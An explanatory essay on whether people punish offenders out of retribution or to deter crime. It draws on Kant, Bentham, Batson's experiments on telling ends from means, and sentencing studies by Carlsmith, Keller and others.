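# Do People Punish for Its Own Sake? The Evidence on Retribution and Deterrence as Motives

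## Desert, deterrence and the question of motive

Punishment is a burden deliberately imposed on people because the punisher believes they have done wrong. A court punishes a burglar by sending him to prison, and a parent punishes a child who hit her sister by taking away her sweets. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether, and why, it is right to punish. Psychologists, economists and biologists have instead studied what people want when they punish. People may want less wrongdoing in future, or they may want wrongdoers to get what they deserve and would still want this if punishment prevented nothing.

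An ordinary prison sentence satisfies both the wish for retribution and the wish to deter crime, so it is hard to tell from the outside which one motivates it. The motive needs explaining because punishment is meant to burden people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* compares punishment with taxation, which also burdens people. A state would gladly pay for its roads without burdening anyone if it could, but a punishment that burdened nobody would have failed.

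### What punishment might be for

Retribution, also called just deserts, means punishing a wrongdoer because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong and regardless of the consequences. Its classic defender is the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints a passage in which Kant holds that a court may never punish "merely as a means to promote some other good", whether for the criminal or for society. Kant imagines the people of an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He says they must execute the last murderer in their prison before they leave. There will soon be no society for the execution to protect, so anyone who agrees with Kant can justify it by little except desert. Kant also says that if a condemned man offers to undergo dangerous medical experiments in return for his life, the court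 must refuse, however much the doctors would learn. He distinguishes retribution from revenge and says that nobody may punish out of hatred, though ordinary people may not separate the two so clearly when they punish.

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism and Kant's contemporary, started from the opposite end. "All punishment in itself is evil", he wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), and a state should inflict it only where it promises to keep out some greater evil. A footnote to the chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* lists the ways in which it might do that, and the modern vocabulary follows the list fairly closely:

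- Special deterrence discourages the offender from offending again, through fear of another penalty.
- Incapacitation makes the offender physically unable to offend again, for instance by locking him up. Bentham called this "disablement".
- General deterrence discourages other people, who see what happened to the offender. Bentham called it "example" and thought it the most important end, since the people who might be tempted far outnumber the one offender.

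Bentham called the effect on the offender's will "reformation", but later writers usually use that word for something narrower than special deterrence. A reformed thief has come to care about not stealing, while a deterred one still wants the money but is afraid of prison.

In the same footnote, Bentham also mentions the pleasure that punishment gives to the injured party and to others who are angry with the offender. He was willing to count this pleasure as a benefit when it required no extra punishment, but he would not allow punishment for the sake of the pleasure alone, because he thought it could never equal the pain. Although he opposed retribution, he took it for granted that people enjoy it.

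The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment also expresses condemnation, which distinguishes it from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. This communicative aim does not fit neatly under either desert or prevention. Someone may want an offender to understand that he did wrong so that he will behave better, or simply because he ought to face it.

### Justification, motive and evolution

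People often confuse three questions about punishment. What, if anything, justifies it? What are people trying to achieve when they punish? And what effect made the disposition to punish spread during evolution?

Kant and Bentham were writing about what justifies punishment. Bedau and Kelly (2003) address the same question in *Punishment*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when they divide theories into those that justify punishment by the good it does and those that justify it by the wrong already committed. A theory of what a state may do doesn't establish what motivates a juror. Deterrence might be the only good reason to punish and retribution the most common actual one, or the reverse.

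Facts about motive can serve as premises in an argument about justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Retributive Justice* discusses one example, the argument that the intuition in favour of desert merely reflects what Nietzsche called *ressentiment*, a mixture of fear, envy, cruelty and other unpleasant feelings. But the argument also needs the premise that an intuition with such a source is no guide to what is right, and psychology cannot establish that.

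The question of why punishment evolved is easy to confuse with the question of what motivates punishers, because both can be phrased as "why do people punish?" Biologists separate them by distinguishing proximate from ultimate causes. The proximate cause of eating is hunger or enjoyment of the food, while the ultimate cause is that ancestors with an appetite ate and survived. *Optimizing the Social Utility of Judicial Punishment* (2022) applies the distinction to punishers, who act on what they call a sense of justice without calculating the long-run effects. A disposition to punish could therefore have spread because it deterred exploiters, even if the people who have it simply want to see exploiters suffer.

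*Punishment: One Tool, Many Uses* (2019) suggests that punishment may have evolved primarily to stop the punisher from falling behind the target, or to put the punisher ahead, with deterrence as a useful by-product. *Adaptationist Punishment in Humans* (2013) similarly objects to calling punishment "altruistic" merely because somebody benefits from it. The benefit might be what the punisher wanted, or the reason natural selection favoured punishment, or neither. The claim that people punish to keep cooperation going could therefore be correct about why punishment evolved but wrong about what motivates people to punish.

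Bedau and Kelly point out that justifying the practice of punishment differs from justifying a particular act of punishment. A legislature may set up courts to reduce crime, while a judge in those courts asks only what the defendant did and what the rules prescribe for it. One person can reason in both ways. A juror might want prisons to exist because they deter crime, and still base each sentence on how bad the crime was. Her attention to desert in individual cases would then tell us little about whether she values retribution as an end (a terminal value) or as a means to safety (an instrumental one).

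### How severe a deterrent has to be

To find out which motive is at work, one needs to know what each would recommend. Deterrence gives the more definite recommendation, because it comes with a formula. A would-be offender does not face the penalty in the statute book. He faces a chance of it:

expected penalty = probability of being caught × severity of the penalty

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker treats crime as a choice like any other. People offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. His colleague George Stigler built on this account in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974).

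Suppose that the fine for an offence is 1,000 and that the authorities catch half of the offenders. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so someone who stands to gain 300 from the offence would lose on average by committing it. If the authorities then catch only one offender in ten and the fine stays the same, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and the same person would gain 200 on average. To bring the expected penalty back to 500, the fine has to rise to 500 ÷ 0.1 = 5,000, even though the offence is no worse than before.

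Bentham had already stated the idea, without the arithmetic, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. His seventh rule of proportion is that punishment must grow in magnitude as it "falls short in point of certainty". He went further for crimes like counterfeiting, where detection is rare and one offence suggests a habit. For these, he argued that the penalty should outweigh the profit from both the detected offence and the others the culprit has probably got away with.

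Stigler offered the formula only as a first approximation. It treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, which they probably are not. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the chance of conviction affects crime more than a change in the punishment does, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later criminological work that also suggests this. If that is right, the fine in the example would have to rise to more than 5,000 to make up for the lost certainty. Either way, the harder a crime is to detect, the more severely a deterrer should punish the offenders who are caught.

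A more damaging objection is that offenders may not know the odds. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) cites work by D. A. Anderson which found that people who get into trouble with the law have little accurate knowledge of their chances of being caught or of the likely penalty. This weakens the case for deterrence as a policy, but it is much less of a problem for the claim that people punish in order to deter, since a punisher can try to deter offenders and fail.

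### Where the two aims part company

Two clerks, Alma and Boris, each embezzle 10,000 from an employer out of greed, and both are caught. Alma's firm audits its books carefully and catches about half of such thefts. Boris's firm keeps poor records and catches about one in ten. On the desert view, they should get the same sentence because they did the same wrong for the same reason. On the deterrence view, Boris should get a longer sentence because his employer was less likely to catch him. If six months is the right sentence for Alma, the formula gives Boris thirty months, two years more, because 0.5 × 6 and 0.1 × 30 both come to an expected three months.

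Desert and deterrence also diverge when the chance of detection stays the same but the reason for the theft changes. Carlsmith and colleagues imagine one embezzler who spends the money on a lavish and lascivious life, and another who passes it on to the company's underpaid workers overseas. On a desert view, the second deserves a lighter sentence. Someone who punishes to deter has, at least on the face of it, no reason to be lenient, because the loss and the chance of detection are the same.

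Publicity matters for general deterrence in a way it doesn't for retribution. A secret punishment can't discourage anyone else, while a widely reported case justifies an especially harsh sentence. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014) gives the extreme example of an unknown man who carefully planned ten murders and a celebrity who drove drunk. Punishing the celebrity might deter more people, but a retributivist would still punish the murderer far more severely. Carlsmith and colleagues note in a footnote that, for general deterrence, it would be enough for potential criminals to *believe* that the culprit had suffered, even if the punishment were faked. They add that hardly anyone would accept this as a general policy.

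The seriousness of a crime separates retribution from deterrence much less well than it seems to, because both aims can call for punishing worse crimes more. Bentham, writing about deterrence, thought that the greater the mischief of an offence, the more punishment was justified to prevent it. He also wanted penalties graded so that a person set on committing some crime would choose the lesser one. Stigler calls this marginal deterrence. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, he points out, the thief may as well take 5,000. If it executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has nothing further to lose by killing. Carlsmith and colleagues are therefore too quick to describe deterrence theory as relatively unconcerned with the size of the harm. Someone who cared only about deterrence would also punish murder more than shoplifting, so when ordinary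 people do this, it is weak evidence that they care about desert.

The chance of detection is more informative, because someone who cared only about desert would ignore it. The sentencing experiments therefore vary such facts and test whether people's sentences change. *Are we innate retributivists?* raises a worry about this method, which is that someone who punishes to prevent crime can also insist that the punishment fit the crime. So a person who refuses to give Boris his extra two years may still want to prevent crime, but object to doing it at his expense.

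### Victims and bystanders

It also matters who punishes. In second-party punishment the victim punishes the wrongdoer, while in third-party punishment an observer whom the wrong did not harm does so. Jurors are third parties, as are people who read about a crime in an experiment and propose a sentence. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) studied both kinds of punisher in games played for money.

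Retribution is hard to study in victims because they have so many other reasons to punish. A man whose neighbour has cheated him may want his money back or, failing that, may want the cheat to end up no better off than he is. He may expect to deal with the neighbour again, or worry that others will think he is easy to cheat. Each of these reasons would lead him to punish the neighbour even if he had never thought about desert.

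Bystanders have fewer personal reasons to punish than victims do. *The Motivational Basis of Third-Party Punishment in Children* (2020) notes that many people make a personal sacrifice to punish an offender who has done nothing to them, even when punishing brings them no immediate benefit. Such punishment is harder to explain as an attempt to recover a loss or get even, which makes desert a more plausible motive.

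But deterrence is still a possible motive. A bystander may want to protect the next victim, or suspect that she will be the next victim herself. She may also hope that onlookers will think well of her for stepping in. Being a bystander mostly removes personal grievance as a motive. To learn whether she cares about desert or prevention, an experimenter still has to put her in a situation where the two call for different punishments.

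## How to tell an end from a means

Psychologists who study kindness have the same difficulty as those who study punishment. Someone who helps a stranger ends the stranger's trouble and also feels better, and the help alone doesn't show which result she wanted. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare this to having one equation with two unknowns. They propose changing the circumstances so that the person can get one result without the other, then seeing which she pursues. The same method works for punishment, given a clear idea of what an end is.

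### Wanting something for its own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the difference through practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together produce another desire. A woman wants an espresso and believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best one, so she comes to want to go to Main Street. This new desire is instrumental, because she has it only because she wants the espresso. Not every desire can be instrumental, or the chain would run in a circle or never end. Desires that do not come from such reasoning are ultimate desires, and they aim at a terminal value, something the person wants for its own sake.

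The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the same contrast in his 2007 post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live does not depend in the same way on what her survival will lead to. Yudkowsky then finds a flaw in his own definition. If saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would let her die, yet nobody would conclude that he had wanted her alive only as a means to something else. A terminal value can be outweighed by a larger one, so a desire that someone gives up because of its consequences isn't necessarily instrumental.

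Philosophers also speak of "intrinsic value", a phrase that combines two ideas. *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) separates the difference between ends and means from the difference between things that have value in themselves and things that get their value from something else. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) notes that philosophers traditionally treated these as the same, since valuing a thing for its own sake seemed to mean valuing it for its own properties. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) uses mementos as a counterexample. A widow may treasure her husband's watch for its own sake and never use it to tell the time, but she treasures it because it was his. If she learned that a jeweller had swapped it for an identical watch, she would stop caring about the replacement.

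Retribution has the same structure. People who want a thief to suffer want it because of what he did, and if the police turn out to have the wrong man, they stop wanting it. They value his suffering only if he is guilty, much as the widow values the watch only if it was her husband's, but this condition doesn't make his suffering a means to anything.

Introspection is little help in telling ends from means. English uses "want" both for the penicillin and for the sister's life, and Yudkowsky suspects that the brain does not sharply separate means from ends either. Batson and Shaw point out that people can be wrong about their own goals. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a summary of the same research for general readers, warns that asking people why they helped won't work because they often don't know or won't say. The five tests below rely mainly on how people respond when something about the situation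 changes.

### Take the benefit away

The simplest test is to remove the benefit and see whether the desire remains. In *Means and Ends*, Gloor (2015) observes that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together, and suggests a thought experiment about biodiversity. A variety of species may benefit ecosystems, science and human interests. To find out whether they care about biodiversity apart from these benefits, people can imagine a rare rodent whose extinction would have no further consequences and ask themselves whether they would still mind.

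C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, has spent much of his career applying this kind of reasoning to helping. He thinks that people who feel empathy for someone in trouble want that person's welfare as an end. One rival explanation is that they help because they fear what others will think if they refuse. In a study that Batson and his colleagues published in 1986, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read as objectively as possible, then gave them all an unexpected chance to spend time with her. For half the students, sealed envelopes ensured that nobody, including Janet, would find out if they refused. The rest knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out.

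The students who felt more empathy offered Janet more of their time even when nobody would know, which suggests that fear of disapproval does not explain the link between empathy and helping.

However, secrecy removed only the concern about other people's opinions. A student might still have wanted to avoid feeling guilty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people believe God would know about a refusal and punish unkindness. The test can rule out suspected benefits one at a time, but it cannot show that no others remain. It also works only if the participants believe that the benefit is gone.

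### Supply the benefit some other way

If people want something only for what it brings, they should lose interest once they get the benefit elsewhere. Batson and Shaw illustrate this with two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money, and Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she walks past Frank to invite John, Frank can infer that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

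Batson used this reasoning against the most popular selfish explanation of sympathy, that other people's pain distresses us and we help in order to stop our own distress, since leaving would stop it too. In a 1981 experiment, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The video was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter then asked whether the student watching would take her place. Some students who refused had to watch eight more trials, while others were free to leave. The experimenters also varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different.

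If the students helped only to end their own distress, those who could easily leave should have helped less, however much empathy they felt. Only the students with little empathy did so. Those with more empathy helped at a high rate even when they could easily leave. Other experiments with this design gave the same result, except for one in which the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". In that experiment, even the empathic students tended to leave if they could. They may still have cared about Elaine for her own sake, but cared more about avoiding the pain.

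One objection is that someone who feels strongly for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving. Even a purely selfish person would then have to help her to get relief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious objection but cites a 2009 experiment by Stocks and colleagues that varied how easily participants expected to forget the victim. Empathy was associated with helping even when participants expected to forget her fairly easily.

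Guilt is harder to escape than the sight of someone suffering on a television screen, but Batson's group gave people an excuse for not helping. The researchers let people volunteer to take another person's shocks if they first passed a qualifying task, and told some of them that most people failed it. Anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try very hard. When the standard was difficult, people with little empathy performed worse, while people with high empathy performed better.

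For this test to work, the substitute has to provide the full benefit, and the participants have to know that it does. If they still help, the experimenter has ruled out only that benefit as their goal. Batson's participants, for instance, might have wanted to uphold a principle of fairness rather than to make Elaine's life better.

### Change the size of the benefit

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* turns the penicillin case into arithmetic. The value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

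expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (utility of the outcome × its probability given the action)

Let the sister's survival be worth 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the drug is worth 0.6 to her brother in expected utility. If she had a resistant strain and the drug raised her chance only to 0.4, it would be worth 0.1. If it did not raise her chance at all, it would be worth nothing. An instrumental desire to give her the drug should weaken as that value falls. If the brother wanted to give it just as much in all three cases, he would have to have some other reason.

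A choice between two options can hide this. Free penicillin is worth giving whether it adds 0.6 or 0.1, so a brother who can only accept or refuse will accept in both cases. The experimenter has to measure something that comes in degrees, such as how far the brother would drive to get the penicillin.

People handle quantities badly, even quantities of things they may want for their own sake. Desvousges and colleagues found in 1993 that people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A desire that does not follow the size of the benefit may therefore still be instrumental, if the person did not take in the number. The opposite result can also mislead, if something else varies with the size of the benefit. A parent who is keener on medicine for a graver illness may be responding to how much good it will do or simply to how ill the child looks.

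### Tell the person that the means fails

Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants chocolate and pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza. He takes out the keys because he no longer believes they will get him chocolate. Ordering the pizza is evidence that chocolate was the end, since someone who wants an end will usually look for another way to reach it when one way fails.

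Unlike the shopper, people often don't believe what they hear. A man who takes vitamins every winter to prevent colds may dismiss a trial that found no effect, because he distrusts trials or remembers a winter without a cold. He keeps taking the pills, though he takes them only for his health. He may also say that they give him energy. If he finds a new reason each time an old one fails, that suggests the stated reasons were never why he took them, but someone who really had several reasons would do the same. And if he stops taking the pills, he may only be trying to please his doctor.

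### See what satisfies the desire

Batson and Shaw hold that a goal-directed motive loses its force once the person reaches the goal, so whatever ends a desire is evidence of what the desire was for. In a 1988 experiment, Batson and colleagues led participants to expect that they could spare another person electric shocks without giving anything up. Half then learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. Half of those who could still help, and half of those who could not, also learned that the other person no longer faced any shocks. Participants who felt empathy cheered up when the threat was over, whether or not they had done anything to end it. If they had wanted the credit for helping, losing the chance should have disappointed them.

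Empathic people's pleasure at a victim's relief does not prove that they helped in order to feel it. People tend to be pleased when they reach any goal, including an unselfish one, and Batson and Shaw distinguish this from the stronger claim that pleasure is all anyone ever pursues. But K. D. Smith and colleagues proposed in 1989 that empathic people do help for the pleasure of sharing in the victim's relief. The mood results fit this proposal and altruism equally well, since the pleasure is the same whoever provides the relief. An experimenter can test between the two explanations by varying whether helpers expect to hear how the victim fared, as *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) did in one of three experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence counts against each of the selfish explanations Batson's group tested, though some researchers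 remain unconvinced.

People can also feel satisfied before they achieve their end. A woman who is late for work feels relieved as soon as she finds her keys, although she wants them only as a means of getting there. Her relief doesn't show that she wanted the keys for their own sake unless she knew they would not get her anywhere.

### Habits, rules and former means

If people still want something after it stops bringing any benefit, they seem to value it for its own sake. But people also act out of habit or follow a rule because it usually works, and something they once wanted only as a means can become an end.

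The classic evidence on habit comes from rats. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then used a procedure called outcome devaluation, making the pellets repulsive by injecting the rats with a drug that caused nausea after they had eaten some. When the rats returned to the lever, it delivered nothing, so they had to rely on what they had already learned. They pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellets. In 1982, however, Adams found that this depended on practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

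The well-practised rats probably pressed the lever because the sight of it had come to trigger the press, not because they valued pressing as an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gęsiarz and Crockett argued in 2015 that some human helping is similar. People whose kindness has been rewarded in the past may keep being kind even when it brings them nothing, without any ultimate desire behind it.

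People can also follow a rule when doing so is useless. A driver who always signals before turning will signal even on an empty road. She is using a heuristic, a simple rule that she applies without checking whether it helps in each case. This can be sensible, since checking every road would be more trouble than signalling. Removing the benefit in one case will therefore not reveal that she signals for safety. To find that out, one would have to convince her that signalling does nothing for safety in general and see whether she stops.

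In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport described how a means can turn into an end. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea when he is old and rich, and a miser who learned to save when he was poor may go on hoarding money he will never spend. Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives, because the desire no longer depends on the purpose it once served. The encyclopedia's definition does not quite fit such a person, because it counts a desire as instrumental if practical reasoning either *produced* or *sustained* it. Reasoning may have produced the miser's desire for money, but it no longer sustains it. His motive depends on what he wants now, which is money for its own sake.

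### What the tests predict for punishment

Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that upholding justice is ever an ultimate goal, and of none that rules it out. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, noted that revenge can make people want someone harmed, which is neither a self-interested desire nor a kind one. Whether anybody ever wants this as an ultimate end is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a harder question. For punishment, the five tests come out as follows:

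| What changes | Someone who punishes to deter | Someone who punishes for desert |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing this offender can no longer prevent any crime | Loses interest in punishing | Wants it as much as before |
| Something else prevents the same crimes | Accepts that instead | Still wants the offender punished |
| Punishment would prevent more crime, or less | Wants a harsher sentence, or a milder one | Keeps to what the wrong deserves |
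| The punisher learns that punishment does not deter | Looks for something that does | Carries on punishing |
| Crime falls but the offender goes free | Is satisfied | Is dissatisfied |

An experimenter who wants to remove the benefit of punishment has to remove all of it. An offender who is now paralysed may be unable to offend again, but his sentence could still deter other people. The punisher also has to believe that nobody will be deterred, which may be hard if she has always assumed that punishment deters. Many people presumably want both retribution and deterrence, in which case removing deterrence should shorten the sentence they want without reducing it to zero.

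Punishing someone when it does no good doesn't prove a desire to give wrongdoers what they deserve. Sripada and Stich proposed in 2006 that people have ultimate desires to comply with their culture's norms. A juror with such a desire might convict and sentence because her society expects jurors to, and would be just as content with a norm of leniency if she had grown up with one.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a person wants less crime but gives offenders the sentences they deserve because she assumes that this rule usually deters. She would punish an offender even when the punishment prevents nothing, much as a driver signals on an empty road, and she might feel satisfied as soon as she had passed sentence. In most of these tests she would look like a retributivist. She should respond differently from one when she learns that the rule itself does not reduce crime, because she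 would then have no reason to keep it, though she might need time and reflection to see this.

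## Which facts change the sentences people assign

In most experiments on sentencing, researchers vary a fact that affects how much crime a sentence would prevent and check whether people assign different sentences. Psychologists call this method policy capturing, because researchers can infer from people's decisions which considerations they follow, even if people could not name them.

### How policy capturing works

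Researchers first look for facts that matter to one aim but not the other. In their 2002 paper, Carlsmith and colleagues chose the size of the harm and extenuating circumstances as relevant to desert, and the chance of detection and the publicity of the case as relevant to deterrence. They took these from philosophers and legal scholars, and ordinary people might not have made the same connections. So they gave 117 Princeton students a short description of each theory and asked them to sort nine pieces of information under desert, deterrence or neither. Five were controls, such as the offender's age. For each of the other four, between 68 and 76 per cent of the students chose the expected theory, with the lowest share for the chance of detection.

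Next, the researchers write several versions of a short story about a crime, called a vignette. Varying two facts, each with two possible values, gives four versions. Each participant usually reads only one version and proposes a punishment, and the researchers compare the averages. Suppose the average sentence is the same for hard-to-detect and easy-to-detect thefts, but twice as long for large thefts as for small ones. Then the size of the theft influenced the sentences and the chance of detection did not, whatever reasons the participants would have given.

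Inferring people's motives from the facts that influence their sentences requires two more assumptions, neither of which is obviously true. The first is that people who want to deter crime know which facts bear on deterrence and adjust their sentences accordingly. The second is that people who respond to the size of the theft do so because they think a larger theft deserves a harsher sentence.

### Seriousness and the risk of reoffending

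Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson tested incapacitation before they turned to deterrence. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), they had 54 university students read ten criminal cases that varied in the seriousness of the offence and the offender's likelihood of reoffending. People who want prison to keep dangerous offenders off the streets should give longer sentences to those who are likely to reoffend. The students punished serious offences more severely, but the risk of reoffending made no difference to their sentences. Carlsmith and colleagues later added that the best predictor of punishment was the seriousness of the crime, particularly how much moral outrage it provoked.

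In a second study by Darley and colleagues, 83 undergraduates considered an offender whose violence came from a brain tumour. This was the only case in which they wanted to lock someone up to prevent future harm rather than to give him what he deserved.

The exception shows that the students could respond to danger when they thought it mattered, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it in the earlier result. But it doesn't show that they cared about danger only when an offender didn't deserve punishment. Confining a man with a brain tumour is more like quarantine than punishment. The students may have wanted protection from ordinary offenders too, and thought that a deserved prison sentence already provided enough.

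### Detection and publicity

To study deterrence, Carlsmith and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 336 Princeton students and three variants of one design. In one variant, the offender had either embezzled from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits, and the crime was either easy or very difficult to detect. In another, the offender always embezzled, either to give the money to the company's underpaid overseas workers or to fund a lavish life and pay gambling debts. The third used the same two crimes as the first but varied the amount of publicity instead of the difficulty of detection, with either wide publicity or almost none.

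The students rated how severe the punishment should be on a scale from 1 to 7. With the three variants combined, the averages were:

| | Less deserving of punishment | More deserving of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect, or little publicity | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Hard to detect, or wide publicity | 4.17 | 5.46 |

From left to right, the average rises from about 4.1 to 5.4. On a separate scale of prison terms, the sentence rose from several months to slightly more than a year. From top to bottom, the average rises by about a tenth of a point, well within what chance would produce. Desert accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the ratings. It also seemed to affect punishment through the students' reactions to the crime. Once the researchers accounted for how serious and outrageous each student found the crime, the version the student had read no longer predicted the punishment.

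A second study, with 329 students, made the contrasts stronger. The worse offender dumped toxic waste for personal profit, while the other embezzled to help underpaid workers. The researchers also combined the two deterrence facts, so that the crime was either extremely hard to detect and likely to be widely reported, or easy to detect and likely to go unreported. This time they confirmed that the students had taken these facts in. On 7-point scales, the students rated the difficulty of detection at 5.6 in the first condition and 2.8 in the second, and the publicity at 5.4 and 2.3. Yet neither fact affected their sentences. Desert raised the average sentence from 2.9 to 5.0, or from three or four weeks in jail to a year.

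So inattention doesn't explain the result, but people can notice a fact without knowing how it should affect the sentence. Most students already have some idea that poisoning a river is worse than falsifying accounts. They are less likely to know how much extra prison time a low detection rate calls for, and each student read about only one crime, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Carlsmith and colleagues partly address this worry in a footnote, which describes a further experiment that gave people a comparison. They asked 138 students to sentence the toxic dumper, then told them that in the ten years since the law was written, the harm from such dumping had either stayed the same or grown, and the crime had either stayed as common or become more common. When the harm had grown, 21 per cent more of the students raised their sentence than when it hadn't. When the crime had become more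 common, only 5 per cent more did, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the crime's frequency to finally have an effect in this experiment, and were surprised when it didn't. They wonder whether people think it unfair to punish one man more because others now commit the same crime. If so, the students may have cared about deterrence but been unwilling to punish him more to achieve it.

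### Would a deterrer have sentenced differently?

Policy capturing would be more convincing if people who were definitely trying to deter adjusted their sentences to the facts that matter for deterrence. In the second study, they didn't. After choosing a sentence in their own way, 96 of the students sentenced the same offender twice more, once according to each theory. For deterrence, they read an explanation of the expected-penalty formula and were told explicitly that the penalty should rise if the authorities are unlikely to catch the offender. Their average rating rose from 3.8 to 4.8 regardless of how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity it would get, so they seem to have taken deterrence to mean being tougher on everybody.

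These students were trying to deter crime and had just read how to do it, yet they still ignored detection and publicity when assigning sentences. So when other students ignored the same facts without any instructions, we can't infer from their sentences that they had no wish to deter.

Carlsmith and colleagues can reply that the students' first sentences, which averaged 3.8, matched the ones they gave when told to sentence for desert, which averaged 3.7. When told to sentence for deterrence, they averaged 4.8. So even if people have a crude idea of deterrence, they weren't applying it when left to themselves. This is better evidence than the indifference to detection, but it would be stronger if different people had given the desert sentences. Students who had chosen a sentence a few minutes earlier may have seen no reason to change it when asked what the offender deserved, especially if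 they had thought of their first answer as the right sentence. They could have arrived at that answer by thinking about what courts usually do rather than about desert.

Other research suggests that people overlook the chance of detection because nobody has pointed out why it matters. Baron and Ritov (2009), as summarised in *Is It All About Retribution?* (Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig, 2020), found that people generally ignored it when judging punishments unless the researchers specifically told them to consider the bad consequences of doing so. The Princeton students, for whom being told the rule was not enough, might therefore have followed it if they had been made to think about what happens without it.

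The seriousness of the crime has the opposite weakness as evidence. It clearly affects sentences, but a follower of Bentham would also punish graver crimes more. Goodwin and Benforado argued in 2015 that this confounds any study that treats the size of the harm or the offender's intent as a sign of retribution. *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* (Rehren and Zisman, 2022) describes this objection as somewhat overstated, but accepts it as an important worry about its own method and those of other studies.

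Carlsmith and colleagues anticipated the objection. One of their two answers is that a true utilitarian punishes only as much as needed to keep a crime rare, so murder need not carry a heavy penalty in a society with hardly any murders. But neither Bentham nor Stigler thought that someone punishing to deter crime could ignore how serious the crime was.

Their other answer is much stronger. In the variant where every offender embezzled and only the reason differed, students still punished the gambler more than the man who helped the workers, by 4.5 to 3.7. Someone who punishes to deter has a less obvious reason to do this. Still, the researchers treat the harm in the two cases as equal, and a student might not. Money that reaches badly paid workers does some good, so the theft is arguably less worth preventing. The gambler's motive also matters for prevention, since a man with gambling debts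 seems likely to steal again, although the 2000 study suggests that people do not sentence by that risk. The gap was also smaller, at 0.8 points, than the 1.4 points in the variants that compared embezzlement with toxic waste.

These results make it unlikely that people choose sentences by calculating their deterrent effect. They fit the view that people care about desert for its own sake. But people could also give these answers if they want less crime, suppose that proportionate sentences generally achieve this, and never think about the odds.

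### What people ask before they sentence

In all of these vignettes, the researchers decide what participants know. Kevin Carlsmith (2006), and later Keller and colleagues (2010), instead gave people very little information about a crime and let them ask for more before choosing a punishment. According to Twardawski and colleagues, participants mainly wanted to know about the crime itself, such as how much harm it had done. This answers the objection that people consider harm only because the researchers mention it, although participants still had to choose their questions from a prepared set.

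Keller and colleagues worked in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. In their second experiment, participants had to punish a burglar and could pick five items of information, one at a time. Some items concerned desert, some deterrence and some incapacitation. The researchers scored each aim by how early participants asked about it, giving 5 points for the first choice, 4 for the second, and so on down to 1. Someone whose first, third and fourth choices concerned desert would give it 10 of the 15 possible points (5 + 3 + 2).

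Rehren and Zisman repeated the experiment in Britain with more items and a wider range of crimes, from handling stolen property to murder. They preregistered it, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Among participants who received no special instructions, desert scored 9.18, incapacitation 5.57 and deterrence 0.25. This supports the intuitive retributivism hypothesis, the claim that desert drives ordinary people's punishment much more than any expected benefit does.

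The incapacitation score was slightly above chance. There were four items for each aim, so a person choosing blindly would have given each aim 5 points on average. Participants could ask about dangerousness only by giving up a question about something else, so it is odd that they asked about it this often if they cared only about desert. They may have wanted the information and then not acted on it, as the students in the 2000 study did not, or they may have thought that a man who says he would do it again deserves more punishment.

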